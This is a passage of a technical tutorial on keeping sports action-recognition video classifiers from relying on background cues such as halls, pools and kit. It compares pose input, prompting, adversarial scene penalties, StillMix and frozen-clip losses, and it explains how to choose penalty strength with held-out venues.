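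Pasting can introduce a new spurious cue. If the club pasted only its rare pairings, cut edges would appear mainly on south-hall forehands and north-hall backhands, and the network could use the edges together with the hall to predict the stroke. The club should therefore paste the same share of every stroke into every hall, including the hall where the clip was filmed. It should also keep some unedited clips, since the classifier will be used on unedited footage.

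New backgrounds are a good choice when the network has to work in unfamiliar venues, filming there is impossible, and the segmentation is clean. They take computing time and somewhat reduce accuracy in familiar settings.

### Prompts for language models

Developers who use a commercial video language model usually cannot retrain it, but they can change its instructions. Zhou and colleagues tested different instructions with GPT-4o mini on action-swap videos with five possible answers. The plain question "What is the action being performed?" gave an SHAcc of 39.1% and an SBErr of 51.4%. Telling the model to focus on the person and ignore the background improved these to 40.9% and 47.0%. Telling it to use only the background worsened them to 35.8% and 53.0%.

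Adding "a video of a human" before each answer option lowered SBErr to 46.7%, slightly lower than with the instruction to focus on the person. But it also lowered SHAcc to 33.9%, so the model gave more unrelated answers.

They then had GPT-4.1 write 20 prompts, using each prompt's scores as feedback for the next. The feedback scores came from a quarter of the videos, and the published scores came from the rest. The best prompt began "Ignore where the video takes place" and asked what the person was doing, based only on their movements. It gave an SHAcc of 46.7% and an SBErr of 41.6%, almost ten points below the plain question's.

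Small changes in wording affected SBErr. All eight prompts that began with "Ignore" or "Disregard" scored between 41.6% and 43.8%, while ten of the other twelve scored between 46.4% and 50.3%. This pattern may not hold for newer models, so developers should test several wordings on their own model and sport. The tests did not measure how the prompts affect accuracy on ordinary clips. Even with the best prompt, the model chose the background's action in about two out of five videos, so prompting is worthwhile mainly because it takes little effort.

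### Body joints as input

Pose estimation software locates points on a person's body in each frame, usually 17, such as the wrists, knees and eyes. A classifier that receives only these points has no direct access to the hall, the lighting or the kit. This is the only input described here that removes both the background and the clothing.

Many classifiers treat the joints as a graph, with links between neighbouring joints and between successive positions of the same joint. Duan and colleagues draw them as heatmaps instead. For joint k at position (x_k, y_k), the value at pixel (i,j) is

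J_k(i,j) = c_k · exp( −[ (i − x_k)² + (j − y_k)² ] / 2σ² )

where c_k is the pose software's confidence and σ sets the size of the spot. Each joint becomes a blurred spot that is fainter when the software is less certain. Stacking the heatmaps over time produces a small video of moving spots, which an ordinary video network can classify. Duan and colleagues report that this copes better with errors in the joints than graph networks do, because a small shift in coordinates can completely change a graph network's prediction.

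Poses can still contain some information about the venue. If the pose software often misses wrists in a dark hall, missing or faint wrists become a cue for that hall. The developer can check for this by training a classifier to predict the venue from the poses of players hitting the same stroke. The joint positions also reflect the camera's viewpoint and the athlete's build.

Pose input does not force a model to use movement either. For *HMDB* (Kuehne, Jhuang and colleagues, 2011), the paper that introduced HMDB51, online workers marked 14 joints in every frame of 45 UCF Sports clips, five from each of nine actions. A classifier given the joints from a single frame identified the action more than 98% of the time, compared with 11% for chance, because posture differs so much between actions such as golf and diving.

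Part of that score may come from leaving out only one clip at a time for testing, because many UCF Sports clips of the same action share a location. Those clips may therefore share a camera angle, which makes the postures look more alike. The scene also helped identify the action. Using a rough description of the layout of three frames, 60.0% of UCF Sports clips were classified correctly, slightly more than the 58.6% with features that included movement.

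On ten HMDB51 actions, including walking, running and climbing stairs, a model using joint positions from a single frame scored only 35%, while one using movement features from the whole clip scored 54%. Whether a pose model needs movement therefore depends on the labels. A developer can check this by testing the model on single frames or shuffled frames, as with ordinary video.

### Pose results in gymnastics and diving

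FineGym and Diving48 are a fairer test of pose input than a mixture of sports, because their labels differ mainly in the movement. Ul Hassan and colleagues compared video, joint graphs and joint heatmaps, separately and together, on Diving48 and the two FineGym subsets.

| Input | Gym99 | Gym288 | Gym288, classes counted equally | Diving48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 93.6% | 89.1% | 68.0% | 87.5% |
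| Joint graph | 94.1% | 85.6% | 62.8% | 86.2% |
| Joint heatmaps | 94.6% | 86.3% | 67.7% | 82.7% |
| Graph and heatmaps | 95.6% | 87.9% | 68.5% | 87.4% |
| Video and graph | 96.8% | 93.6% | 74.8% | 91.7% |
| All three | 97.1% | 94.3% | 76.2% | 92.9% |

With both pose formats, the model did about as well as with video on Diving48, and two points better on Gym99. Removing the scene therefore did much less harm here than in the experiment with segmented people. The difference is probably due to the labels, since a pool does little to distinguish one dive from another, while many of the everyday actions in Kinetics involve a particular object or place. Training may also have contributed, because the model in the segmentation experiment was trained from scratch on only eight frames per clip.

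Combining pose with video added 5.5 points on Diving48 and 6.4 on Gym288. Other combined models in the same comparison had already reached 91.3% and 92.5% on Diving48 in 2024. Video may help by showing details that the joints omit, such as how the body is turned or where the hands touch the bar. But with video, the model can again use the pool, the competition and the leotard as cues. Ul Hassan and colleagues did not test their model on altered backgrounds or unseen venues, so their results do not show how much of the gain comes from these cues.

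Combining all three inputs brought the largest gains, 24 to 28 points, on the rarest elements in Gym288. These are also the elements where the gymnast's identity could help most. Identity alone cannot explain the gains, because the video-only model could use it too, but a test on gymnasts absent from the training data would still be worthwhile.

The combined model runs three networks on every clip, with 75.2 million parameters in total. This total excludes the software that finds the athlete and the joints, which requires additional computation.

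A pose-only model is better when the labels depend on body movement, the athlete is clearly visible and the venues will change. If the ball matters, its position can be added as an input. The rule-based tennis detector, which used ball tracks and poses, did well on phone footage. A combined model suits familiar venues, or new ones if it passes a test there.

### When the tracking fails

Published pose accuracies often depend on help that a working system would not have. FineGym footage shows dozens of spectators, so Duan and colleagues extracted poses using hand-marked boxes around the gymnast in every frame. To build a set of Gym288 poses for *FineTec*, Shao, Shi and Liu (2025) started with hand-drawn boxes in the first frame of 39,092 clips. They then used software to track the gymnast and removed invalid or inaccurate sequences.

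Even good pose-estimation software makes mistakes on competition footage. In *YourSkatingCoach*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2024) checked the automatic poses for 50 figure-skating videos from an existing dataset and found 14 faulty, often with elbows or wrists missing. In the gymnastics videos of FineGym, the presence of judges, coaches and spectators caused errors, and frequent changes of camera angle interrupted the tracking. They corrected the data by hand, but the poses for the balance beam remained poor because handstands and mid-air turns are hard to detect.

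In team sports, the software also has to tell players apart. *Group Activity Recognition using Unreliable Tracked Pose* (Thilakarathne, Nibali and colleagues, 2024) tested a volleyball model that analyses each player's joints as a separate sequence. Its performance fell by 14.3% when automatic tracking replaced hand-marked tracks. If the software loses a player and then gives them a new identity, the model receives one movement as two unrelated fragments.

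Their system draws all the players' skeletons in one picture, with a colour for each identity. A lost track appears only as a change of colour, and performance fell by just 1.1%. However, the system also receives the original video, which helps it recover from tracking errors but makes the hall visible again. Thilakarathne and colleagues warn that models relying on video may learn spurious correlations from small datasets. They recorded netball in varied venues with a different camera position in each match, so holding out matches could test whether this happens.

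A classifier can still work when frames are missing from the joint sequence. Shao and colleagues trained a model to fill the gaps before classifying the sequence. Its accuracy on Gym288 was 81.5% with a quarter of the frames missing and 78.1% with three-quarters missing. However, they removed frames at random, which usually leaves some from every phase of the movement. In practice, pose-estimation software is more likely to fail during the fastest part, such as the twist that distinguishes two elements.

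*Polar Coordinate-Based 2D Pose Prior with Neural Distance Field* (2025) describes two approaches that can improve the poses themselves. One is to train the pose software further on images from the sport, and the other is to correct its output, for example by requiring a swimmer's joints to move consistently from frame to frame. Before trying either, a developer should mark the joints by hand in a few dozen clips from each venue and compare them with the software's output. If the errors are concentrated in one hall or one stroke, they could bias the classifier.

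### Athlete masks for scoring dives

Some sports models predict a judge's score instead of naming the action. Han, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *FineCausal* that the background both informs and misleads such models. They suggest that in diving, the board's structure and the audience's reaction carry useful information, while the lighting and the audience's arrangement can create false associations. They therefore object both to discarding the background and to adding it in a simple way.

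FineCausal compares a new dive with an example whose score is known. It extracts features from the full video and combines them with a mask of the diver to emphasise the body. A graph attention network then mixes the original and masked features, using learned weights for how much each set contributes to the others. A second module divides the dive into stages and lets earlier stages influence later ones. The model uses the differences between the two dives to estimate how far the new score should be from the known one.

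On 3,000 diving videos with athlete masks, the rank correlation between the model's predicted scores and the actual scores was 0.9447, compared with 0.9435 for the previous best method. The model's relative error was about 10% lower than that method's, although another method in the comparison had a slightly lower error still. The correlation was 0.9425 with only the graph attention module and 0.9382 with only the module for stages.

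These experiments do not separate useful background from misleading background. They add and remove whole modules but never change the scene behind a dive, and the training and test videos come from the same dataset. Han and colleagues point out that the attention network gives the original video features a small weight, about 0.01 to 0.04. But those features include both the diver and the background, so the weight does not show which of them the model uses, or whether the background improves the score.

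To separate the two, a developer could keep the diver fixed and change one part of the scene at a time. If a different pool colour or lighting changes the predicted score, the background is misleading the model. If replacing a quiet crowd with a cheering one raises the score, the model is using the audience's reaction. That reaction may predict the judges' marks at a championship, but it isn't available when a diver trains in an empty pool.

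## Training the model to ignore the scene

Cropping, segmentation and pose estimation change the network's input. A developer can instead keep the background in the video and change the training so that relying on the background raises the loss. The trained classifier then runs on ordinary video, without a person detector or pose software.

### Penalising features that reveal the scene

The method of Choi and colleagues has three parts. A feature extractor turns the clip into a list of numbers, an action classifier predicts the action from them, and a scene classifier predicts the type of scene from the same numbers. The scene labels came from a network trained on Places365. The loss is

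L = L_action − λ · L_scene

where both terms are ordinary classification losses and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The scene classifier adjusts its own weights to make L_scene small. The extractor adjusts its weights to make L small, so it has to keep L_action low while pushing L_scene up.

A gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the scene classifier lets the model learn to ignore the scene in one training pass. The layer leaves the features unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward pass. Suppose one weight in the extractor controls how strongly the features respond to the colour of the wall, and a small increase would lower the action loss by 0.3 units and the scene loss by 0.8. Ordinary training would increase the weight. With λ at 0.5, the reversed gradient contributes 0.4 in the other direction, which is more than 0.3, so the weight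 decreases. With λ at 0.2, it contributes only 0.16, so the network still learns to use the wall, but more slowly.

A second loss discourages confident predictions when nobody is visible. Choi and colleagues detected the people in each clip, filled their boxes with the frame's average colour, and trained the network to maximise the entropy of its predictions,

H = −Σ_k q_k · log q_k

where q_k is the probability of action k. Entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely. With two strokes, it is 0.47 bits for a 90–10 prediction and 1 bit for an even one. Training alternates between ordinary clips and clips with the people hidden.

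The scene classifier's accuracy fell from 29.7% to 2.9%, compared with 0.3% for guessing. A low score can also mean that the scene classifier was weak. A better test is to freeze the finished extractor and train a new, larger classifier to predict the scene from its features.

Choi and colleagues trained a network on 200 Kinetics actions with both losses, then fine-tuned it on other datasets without them. Accuracy rose from 53.6% to 56.7% on HMDB51, from 83.5% to 84.5% on UCF101 and from 18.0% to 20.5% on Diving48 with its original labels. On HMDB51, the scene loss alone gave 56.2% and the hidden-person loss alone 55.1%. The relative gain was largest on Diving48, which had the lowest scene bias score, and smallest on UCF101, which had the highest. The correlation between relative gain and scene bias was −0.90 across seven test splits, but these come from only three datasets.

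The Diving48 result shows that the network had a better starting point, but the finished dive classifier may still have relied on the pool, because nothing in the fine-tuning stopped it from learning pool cues again. A sports developer should therefore keep the penalty while fine-tuning on sports footage.

### Using halls as the scene labels

For the table-tennis club, the venue column of the audit is a better source of labels than Places365. However, because the club's footage is unbalanced, a classifier given only the stroke would predict the right hall 90% of the time. A strong penalty on features that predict the hall would therefore also penalise features that describe the swing.

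To avoid this, the developer can give the scene classifier the true stroke as an additional input. The features then affect its loss only through information about the hall that the stroke doesn't already give. The developer can instead weight the clips as described in the previous section, so that hall and stroke are unrelated in the weighted data. Neither approach works for a stroke filmed in only one hall.

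Duan and colleagues describe the same distinction with terms from fairness research. "Independence" means that predictions are unrelated to the scene across all clips, while "separation" means that they are unrelated to the scene among clips with the same true action. Separation is the better aim here, because a perfect stroke classifier would satisfy it even in the club's unbalanced footage.

### Adding a still frame to the clip

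Background erasing needs no scene labels or person detector. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Removing the Background by Adding the Background*, pick one frame x_k of a clip at random and blend it into every frame x_j:

x̂_j = (1 − m) · x_j + m · x_k

One method alters a clip by mixing the same still image into every frame. It draws the image's share of the mix, m, at random between 0 and 0.3, because a larger share blurs the picture too much. The difference between two successive frames of the altered clip is (1 − m) times the original difference, so the movement becomes fainter but keeps its form. Training then brings the features of the altered clip closer to those of the original, for example by adding the squared distance between them to the loss.

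A network could reduce that distance to zero by producing the same features for every clip, so the method needs a second training task. Wang and colleagues got their best results with contrastive learning, which uses no action labels. Its loss for one clip is

−log [ exp(z_o · z_d) / ( exp(z_o · z_d) + Σ_n exp(z_o · z_n) ) ]

where z_o and z_d are the features of the original and altered clip and z_n are the features of other clips. Some of these other clips come from the same video. They show much the same background with different movement, so the network cannot separate them by recognising the place.

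Contrastive learning with background erasing on Kinetics, followed by fine-tuning on Diving48, reached 62.4% accuracy, compared with 47.9% without the erasing. On HMDB51, background erasing raised accuracy from 36.3% to 55.4%. A network trained on Kinetics with action labels scored only 27.4% on Diving48, but different versions of the Diving48 labels could explain much of that gap. In tests by Duan and colleagues, the same network design scored 25.5% with the original labels and 53.9% with the corrected ones.

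The method works better when the added frame comes from the same video. In a separate experiment that used UCF101 for training, the baseline scored 42.1% on HMDB51. Adding a frame from another video raised the score to 46.5%, and adding one from the same video raised it to 52.9%. Blending two moving videos lowered it to 38.1%, which suggests that the method depends on leaving the movement intact.

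Wang and colleagues argue that a frame from the same video works best because its background resembles that of the other frames, so ignoring the added frame amounts to ignoring the background. This argument is weaker when the camera is fixed. If a point on the wall has the value b in every frame, its value after blending is (1 − m) · b + m · b, which is still b. The wall therefore looks the same, and the only visible addition is a faint, frozen copy of the athlete. Background erasing can then train the network to ignore that copy, but the blending does not train it to ignore the wall. Other parts of the training would have to do that, such as comparing different crops of the picture.

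### Table-tennis strokes at MediaEval 2021

This limitation matters for the clearest test of these methods on sport. The 2021 edition of MediaEval, a series of research competitions, included a task to classify similar table-tennis strokes. In *Learning Unbiased Transformer for Long-Tail Sports Action Classification*, Qian, Yu and colleagues noticed that many of the training videos came from the same scene and added background erasing to a video network. Their loss combined the squared distance between the features of the original and altered clips with a classification loss that gives rare strokes more weight.

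| Version | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Video network | 63.40% | 63.35% |
| With more weight on rare strokes | 67.81% | 66.06% |
| With background erasing as well | 75.25% | 74.21% |

The final version won the competition, ahead of a runner-up that scored 68.78%. Erasing the background added 8.15 points on the test set, three times as much as weighting rare strokes. The organisers hid the test labels, so the team could not have tuned the network on them.

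It's less clear why accuracy rose. If the scene had predicted the stroke equally well in the training and test footage, a network that stopped using it should have gained little or even lost accuracy. Perhaps the links between scene and stroke in the training videos were coincidences that did not recur in the test videos. Or the extra loss may have made it harder for a large network to memorise a small training set, which had no clips of two of the serves.

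Qian and colleagues did not report accuracy by venue, so their result does not show how well the network would do in a new hall. One useful experiment would be to hold out each venue in turn, with and without background erasing. Another would be to replace the added frame with faint random noise. If noise helped almost as much, the benefit would have little to do with the scene.

### Mixing in frames that give the answer away

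StillMix, from the work on static bias by Li and colleagues, targets still cues on the person as well as in the background. It has three steps:

1. Train a reference network to predict the action from single frames.
2. Collect the frames on which its predictions are most confident.
3. Blend a random frame from this collection into every frame of a training clip, and keep the clip's own label.

A training clip of someone playing golf may have a faint still from a swimming video laid over it, but its label is still "golf". With many such clips in the training data, a swimsuit or a pool becomes weaker evidence of swimming.

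In the table-tennis club, the collection would consist mostly of north-hall forehands and south-hall backhands. If it has equal numbers from each hall and every blend is half clip and half still, both pictures show the same hall in half of the training clips, and the hall rule is right 90% of the time there. In the other half, the two halls are equally visible, so the rule is right only 50% of the time. Its overall accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, well below the stroke rule's 85%. If the clip and still had unequal shares of the blend, the network could still detect which hall was more visible, so the blending would weaken the cue less.

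The next table compares methods on HMDB51, using the same Swin-T network and the altered test videos from the section on ablation. For frozen people, a lower score is better. FAME pastes the moving parts of a clip onto other backgrounds.

| Training | Ordinary clips | New background, moving | New background, frozen | Contrasted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 43.9% | 20.5% | 27.8% |
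| Losses of Choi and colleagues | 74.7% | 40.0% | 20.2% | 22.9% |
| Background erasing | 74.3% | 43.6% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| FAME | 73.8% | 51.4% | 26.9% | 29.7% |
| StillMix | 74.8% | 51.8% | 13.4% | 40.3% |

FAME and StillMix did about equally well on moving people. But FAME also raised accuracy on frozen people by six points, while StillMix lowered it by seven, so part of FAME's gain came from clothing, equipment and posture.

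The scene and hidden-person losses gave no benefit here, and background erasing had almost no effect. Li and colleagues tested an adapted version of background erasing, which was originally designed for training without labels. Choi and colleagues' losses also failed to improve transfer. Li and colleagues trained another network on Kinetics, froze its features and fitted a linear classifier to HMDB51. Accuracy was 66.7% after ordinary training, 63.8% with those losses and 70.1% with StillMix. The earlier gain of three points came from fine-tuning a weaker network, so it may not carry over to a current model.

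StillMix raised Swin-T's accuracy from 60.2% to 62.5% on the rare-scene clips that Duan and colleagues collected separately from YouTube, and hardly changed its accuracy on ordinary Kinetics clips. Training the reference network takes about 8% as long as training the main one. A developer may be able to skip this step, since random frames worked nearly as well as the most revealing ones. With a network called TSM, contrasted accuracy on HMDB51 was 33.1% with the most revealing frames and 31.2% with random ones. On UCF101, the results were almost equal.

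### Penalising predictions from a frozen clip

A newer method uses the frozen clip itself in training. Fioresi, Dave and Shah (2025), in *ALBAR*, repeat one frame of each training clip to its full length and run the network on both versions. The loss has four terms:

L = L_action(clip) − a · L_action(frozen) + b · Σ_k p_k · log p_k + c · ‖gradient‖

Here p_k is the probability of action k for the frozen clip. The second term penalises the correct answer on that clip. With only the first two terms, the network learned to recognise the action from the still frame and then confidently name a different one. The third term prevents this by favouring equal probabilities for all actions. The fourth keeps training stable by penalising features that change sharply when the frozen clip is altered slightly.

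On the HMDB51 tests in the table above, the method scored 53.5% with moving people and 1.5% with frozen ones, for a contrasted accuracy of 53.2%. Accuracy on ordinary clips fell by 1.1 points. The low score on frozen people is unsurprising because the training penalises almost exactly what that test measures.

The penalty applies only when nothing moves, so a network could avoid it by learning to detect a lack of movement, giving every action the same probability in that case, and still using the background in all other clips. The results on Kinetics suggest that something like this may happen. Contrasted accuracy rose from 25.8% to 44.7%, but nearly all of the improvement came from the frozen clips. Accuracy on moving people with new backgrounds rose only from 43.0% to 44.8%. On 1,038 real clips with rare scenes, Fioresi and colleagues report 57.6% accuracy for ordinary training, 59.2% for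 StillMix and 59.8% for their own method, a lead over StillMix of about six clips.

The same paper corrects a flaw in the altered UCF101 videos. Li and colleagues had cut people out with rectangular boxes, which left snow around the skiers. With masks that follow the body, the ordinary network's accuracy on moving people fell from 42.3% to 18.8%. StillMix had led the frozen-frame method in contrasted accuracy by 54.9% to 47.9%, but with the new masks it trailed by 24.4% to 26.2%. Anyone building a similar test for a sport should check the masks before comparing training methods.

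Pairing each clip of a stroke with a view of the empty court from the same camera may suit the method better. The penalty would then apply to the hall and not to the player's posture. Fioresi and colleagues tried a similar pairing with photographs of birds, matching each picture with its background minus the bird, and accuracy on waterbirds shown on land rose from 50.0% to 59.5%. The network could still get around the penalty by learning to detect an empty court, so the finished model needs a test with players in new halls.

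### Rebuilding the background from the features

Scene labels describe a hall in a single word. For a more detailed check, *SOAR* (Zhai, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adds a decoder trained to rebuild the background image from the extracted features. A gradient reversal layer trains the feature extractor to make that reconstruction difficult.

In open-set recognition, a model must classify the actions it has learned and detect when a clip shows none of them. Background bias can make the model reject a familiar action in an unfamiliar place or accept an unfamiliar action in a familiar place. For example, a badminton classifier might reject a smash in a new hall, or label someone sweeping the court as playing a stroke.

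Rebuilding the whole frame would also penalise features that describe the athlete. Zhai and colleagues therefore estimate the background by taking the median value of each pixel over neighbouring frames, which removes anything that passes through quickly. They also give more weight to areas that provide little evidence for any known action. They measure success by AUC, the probability that the model is more uncertain about a random clip of an unknown action than about a random clip of a known one. AUC was 91.7% without the decoder, 92.1% when the decoder rebuilt whole frames, and 94.1% with both refinements. Adding a scene classifier raised it to 94.6%. The scene classifier alone helped less than the decoder alone, perhaps because its automatic labels were often wrong.

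They also trained a version on ten Kinetics actions and tested it on mimed ones. Accuracy rose from 25.3% to 37.2% on mimed clips and from 91.1% to 92.4% on ordinary clips. Mimetics has only about 140 clips in total for ten actions, so the gain on mimed clips is roughly 17 more clips classified correctly.

This method works well with a fixed camera above a court, because the median of the frames in a rally gives a clean picture of the empty hall. The estimate is poor when the camera follows play, and a goalkeeper who stands still for several seconds becomes part of the estimated background.

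### Several cues at once

A network that cannot use the hall may turn to the kit or the lighting. Duan and colleagues add a separate classifier, with its own reversed gradient, for each factor they want to suppress:

L = L_action − Σ_i λ_i · L_i

They also train a small module that gives more weight to the parts of the picture most relevant to the action. In their test, the training clips showed common scenes for each of 200 Kinetics actions. Accuracy on separately collected clips with rare scenes rose from 51.0% to 58.4%, compared with 55.8% without the module and 55.3% with the losses of Choi and colleagues. Accuracy on ordinary clips fell from 75.1% to 74.6%.

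Penalizing more factors brought small gains. In a test where both scenes and objects differed from the training data, accuracy was 51.7% with no penalty, 53.2% with a penalty for scenes, 53.5% for scenes and objects, and 53.8% for five factors. Duan and colleagues warn that training may fail to converge when the penalties are large. Their method also made no meaningful progress toward their stated aim of separation. Among clips with the same action, the measured link between prediction and scene went from 0.376 to 0.373.

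The accuracy gains on sport are modest. On Diving48 with corrected labels, fine-tuned accuracy rose from 53.9% to 55.7%. In a FineGym test with one example of each of five elements, accuracy rose from 42.2% to 45.5%, where chance is 20%. A sports developer would also need to choose different factors to penalize. An "object" penalty might train the model to ignore the racket or the ball, so hall, lighting, broadcaster and kit are better choices.

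More varied footage helped much more than the penalties. Duan and colleagues sorted web videos by how typical their scenes were and added the least typical third to the training data. This raised accuracy on rare scenes from 51.0% to 64.7% and on ordinary clips from 75.1% to 78.1%. Adding a random third instead gave 62.3% on rare scenes, so some of the gain came from having more clips.

### Separating still from moving features

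Kobayashi and colleagues train two streams together. One receives ordinary video. The other, the still stream, excludes the order of events by analysing frames separately or by using shuffled or frozen input. Training makes the ordinary stream's features statistically independent of the still stream's, using a measure called HSIC, which is high when clips that are similar in one stream also tend to be similar in the other. An optional scene classifier with a reversed gradient adds another penalty. The first row below is a single ordinary stream, and the others use shuffled or frozen input for the still stream.

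| Training | UCF101: ordinary / SHAcc / SBErr | 32 Kinetics actions: ordinary / SHAcc / SBErr |
|---|---|---|
| Single stream | 91.8% / 19.6% / 32.7% | 80.9% / 9.6% / 36.3% |
| Two streams | 91.3% / 25.7% / 25.7% | 74.5% / 16.1% / 30.7% |
| Two streams and scene penalty | 91.0% / 26.7% / 26.7% | 69.5% / 15.0% / 27.5% |

On UCF101, the two streams made person answers as common as background answers and lowered accuracy by half a point. On the 32 Kinetics actions, they lowered accuracy by over six points, and background answers were still nearly twice as common as person answers. The scene penalty further reduced background answers but lowered accuracy by another five points. People find these 32 actions hard to recognise when the frames are out of order, so a method that favours movement should have suited them.

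The version with the lowest HSIC on these actions did not have the least background bias. Each measurement used only 13 to 17 clips, so it may have been too noisy to guide the training well.

### What each method needs and costs

The changes in accuracy below are in percentage points on ordinary test clips.

| Method | Extra requirements | What it suppresses | Change in ordinary accuracy | Likely failure in sport |
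|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses of Choi and colleagues | Scene labels, person boxes | Scene type, predictions without a person | −1.7 on Kinetics, +0.7 on HMDB51 | Labels too coarse to distinguish halls |
| Background erasing | None | An added still frame | 0.0 on Kinetics, +0.4 on HMDB51 | Fixed camera leaves the hall unchanged |
| StillMix | Optional reference network | Still cues anywhere | −0.1 on Kinetics, +0.9 on HMDB51 | Useful posture also loses value |
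| Frozen-clip penalty | None | Predictions without movement | −0.6 on Kinetics, −1.1 on HMDB51 | Network merely detects a lack of movement |
| Background rebuilding | Scene labels | Background detail, scene type | +1.3 on ten Kinetics actions | Moving camera or motionless athlete |
| Several scene classifiers | Labels for every factor | The chosen factors | −0.5 on 200 Kinetics actions | Unstable training, unlisted cues |
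| Two streams | Second stream, optional scene labels | Features shared with still frames | −0.2 to −2.9 on UCF101, −2.9 to −11.4 on 32 Kinetics actions | High cost, noisy measure of independence |

If a network stops using a cue that predicts the label in the test data, its accuracy should fall unless it finds other evidence. A small drop in accuracy on ordinary clips is therefore not in itself a good sign. On HMDB51, the training losses used by Choi and colleagues did not lower accuracy on ordinary clips, but they also did not improve it on new backgrounds.

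For a club with fixed cameras and records of its halls, a scene classifier trained on those records is the most direct option. StillMix is easier to set up and a reasonable first choice when there are no records. No published results compare these methods in sports venues that were not in the training data.

### Does this discard useful evidence?

Zhou and colleagues lost accuracy when they removed the background. This is an objection to scene penalties too, since both methods discard context that often helps. Fioresi and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes nothing in a still frame is useful, which is wrong for most sports. One frame of a diver on the board can show whether the take-off is forwards or backwards.

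The choice of penalty determines how much evidence the model loses. A penalty based on a scene classifier trained to identify the hall applies only to features that differ between halls. Every badminton hall has the same lines and net, so the network can still use them to work out where the player is standing. A penalty on all still information discards the player's position along with the colour of the wall. This loss of evidence is therefore a strong objection to freezing or blending frames, but a much weaker one to a penalty based on hall labels.

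A developer who needs to classify footage from both familiar and new venues can train two networks and apply the penalty only to the one used for new venues.

### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Every method has at least one setting that controls its strength. Fioresi and colleagues show how much this setting matters by varying the weight a on the frozen clip and testing on HMDB51.

| Weight | Ordinary clips | New background, moving |
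|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.9% | 43.9% |
| 0.5 | 73.8% | 48.7% |
| 1 | 73.2% | 53.2% |
| 2 | 67.8% | 44.5% |
| 4 | 51.5% | 27.8% |

Choi and colleagues set the weight of the scene penalty, λ, to 0.5 using validation clips from Kinetics, without consulting the datasets to which they later transferred the network. This kept the final test fair, but validation clips with the same links between scene and action as the training clips are a poor guide for choosing the weight, because they would favour zero. The validation data need to break those links without using the final test venues.

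The badminton federation can do this by setting hall E aside. For each candidate weight, it trains on three of the other four halls and validates on the fourth, repeating this until each of the four has been held out once. The figures below are invented and cover only clears and drops. "Familiar halls" means new sessions in the training halls.

| Weight | Familiar halls | Hall A | Hall B | Hall C | Hall D | Average of A to D |
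|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 83% | 78% | 80% | 57% | 74.5% |
| 0.25 | 92% | 84% | 80% | 82% | 63% | 77.3% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 84% | 81% | 82% | 68% | 78.8% |
| 1 | 88% | 82% | 80% | 81% | 69% | 78.0% |
| 2 | 79% | 74% | 71% | 73% | 62% | 70.0% |

Results for weights of 0.5 and 1 are too similar to tell apart with four halls, so the federation would choose 0.5, which loses less accuracy in familiar halls. Most of the gain comes from hall D, where accuracy rises by 11 points. Repeating the runs with different random initializations would show how much of each difference is due to chance.

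The federation then trains two networks on halls A to D, one with a weight of 0.5 and one with no penalty, and tests both once on hall E. The procedure takes 22 training runs, 20 for validation and two for the final test. If the federation changes the weight because of a disappointing result in hall E, that hall becomes validation data, and a fair test needs another hall.

If there are too few halls for this, the developer can sort the validation clips by how much their scenes resemble the training footage. Zhai and colleagues do this by comparing scene features to find the nearest training clip for each test clip. A suitable penalty should help most on the least familiar scenes. Dividing clips by scene type, as Duan and colleagues do, serves the same purpose. So does using validation clips with new backgrounds, which Fioresi and colleagues made from 20% of their training data. For sport,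 that 20% should consist of whole matches or sessions.
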